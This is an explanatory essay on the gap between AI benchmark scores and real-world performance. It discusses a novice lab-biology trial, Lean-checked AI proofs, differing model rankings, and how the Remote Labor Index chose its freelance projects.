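Language models do well on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

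Only nine people finished, four with models and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. There were hints of a smaller benefit. For example, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though that difference could also be due to chance. The result rules out a very large effect of those models on these beginners, but it is weak evidence about small effects and about the much stronger models of late 2026.

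A written test measures whether the model gives the right answer to a question that an expert has worded. A beginner's success depends on a chain of steps:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{asks})\times P(\text{right answer})\times P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{carries it out})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose that a beginner asks the right question half the time, the model answers 90% of such questions correctly, the beginner understands 80% of the correct answers, and then carries out 30% of those successfully. The chance of success is 10.8%. A perfect model would raise it only to 12%, because the other steps hold it down.

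A skilled user can also notice a model's wrong answer and ask again, so they may succeed together where the model alone would fail. The index of freelance projects does not measure this, because its agents work without a person. A model's score can therefore overstate or understate what its users achieve, much as hospital staff using an image classifier can be less or more accurate than the classifier alone.

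### Proofs that need no answer key

Some of the strongest evidence of what models can do comes from outside benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The model had no earlier solution to memorise, and the result doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors or on easy problems that could inflate an average. People need only confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended conjecture.

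Such results are strong evidence that high scores don't come only from leaked questions or familiar patterns, but it is harder to predict performance on other work from them. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a commentator's post from August 2026, describes Fable failing a simple question that a weaker model got right, a few weeks after Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra.

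Mathematics suits these models unusually well because the problem is fully stated and a program can reject bad attempts, so a system can try thousands of approaches and needs only one to pass. In freelance design, the agent usually gets one chance, and no program can check whether the client will like the result. Models have done some software work at a large scale where similar checks exist. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

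### Why the causes differ from those in vision

An image classifier has the same task on every new photograph, which is to name the object. Researchers can therefore change only the background and measure the effect. For language models, real work differs from benchmark questions in several ways at once, and few studies have tested those differences separately.

METR had the same code marked by automatic tests and by maintainers, so the gap between the results came entirely from the different criteria. Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in certain cases, while maintainers also care whether others can understand and extend it. Few clients or employers write down all such standards. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for the freelance projects, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

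Missing context probably matters less on the Remote Labor Index than in most jobs, because the freelancers supplied all the instructions and files. Staff at Epoch have to gather that information themselves. The developers in METR's 2025 study had years of experience with their projects, and a model could not read much of what they knew because they had never written it down.

Task length is a less certain cause of agents' failures. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that take people longer, even though longer projects offer more chances to go wrong. Agents could finish in minutes coding or digital art that takes people hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, at least across such a mixed set of projects. Within one field, such as programming,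 longer tasks tend to be harder for models.

Several of the failures come from agents not checking their own work, especially when that means looking at a drawing or playing a game. This is a weakness in the models, not in the benchmarks, and the critic agent partly fixed it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) says the newest models' remaining gaps are no longer mostly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for a busy manager to spot.

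### A test built from real jobs is still a sample

A higher score usually means a better model, but models sometimes rank differently on different tests of work. Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 still scored slightly higher on two other tests, in which a judge rates finished work. The test most like a buyer's own work is therefore a better guide than an average of all the tests.

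How closely a benchmark resembles real work depends on how its builders chose the tasks. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. The freelancers also chose which of their past projects to sell, for an average of $41 each. Most of the projects are secret, which protects them from leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how typical they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks marks the index "Not enough info" on its page *Remote Labor Index*.

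Other builders disagree about what the sample should represent. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. That is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but the average score is a poor guide to performance on office work in general. Even tests with a wide range of occupations tend to use self-contained tasks. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of a February 2026 report by Epoch's Brand and Burnham, this is why progress on such tests should go along with economic usefulness but can't indicate full automation.

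The 41.3% automation rate therefore applies only to these projects, under this budget and standard of acceptance. It does not mean a model can do 41.3% of freelance work, let alone 41.3% of jobs. Suppose half of a company's remote work closely resembles the projects in the index and the other half is of kinds the index leaves out. The model's overall rate could then be anywhere from about 21%, if it did none of the second half acceptably, to about 71%, if it did all of it. The company could narrow that range by trying the model on a few dozen of its own recent tasks and having the people who normally approve such work judge the results without knowing their source.
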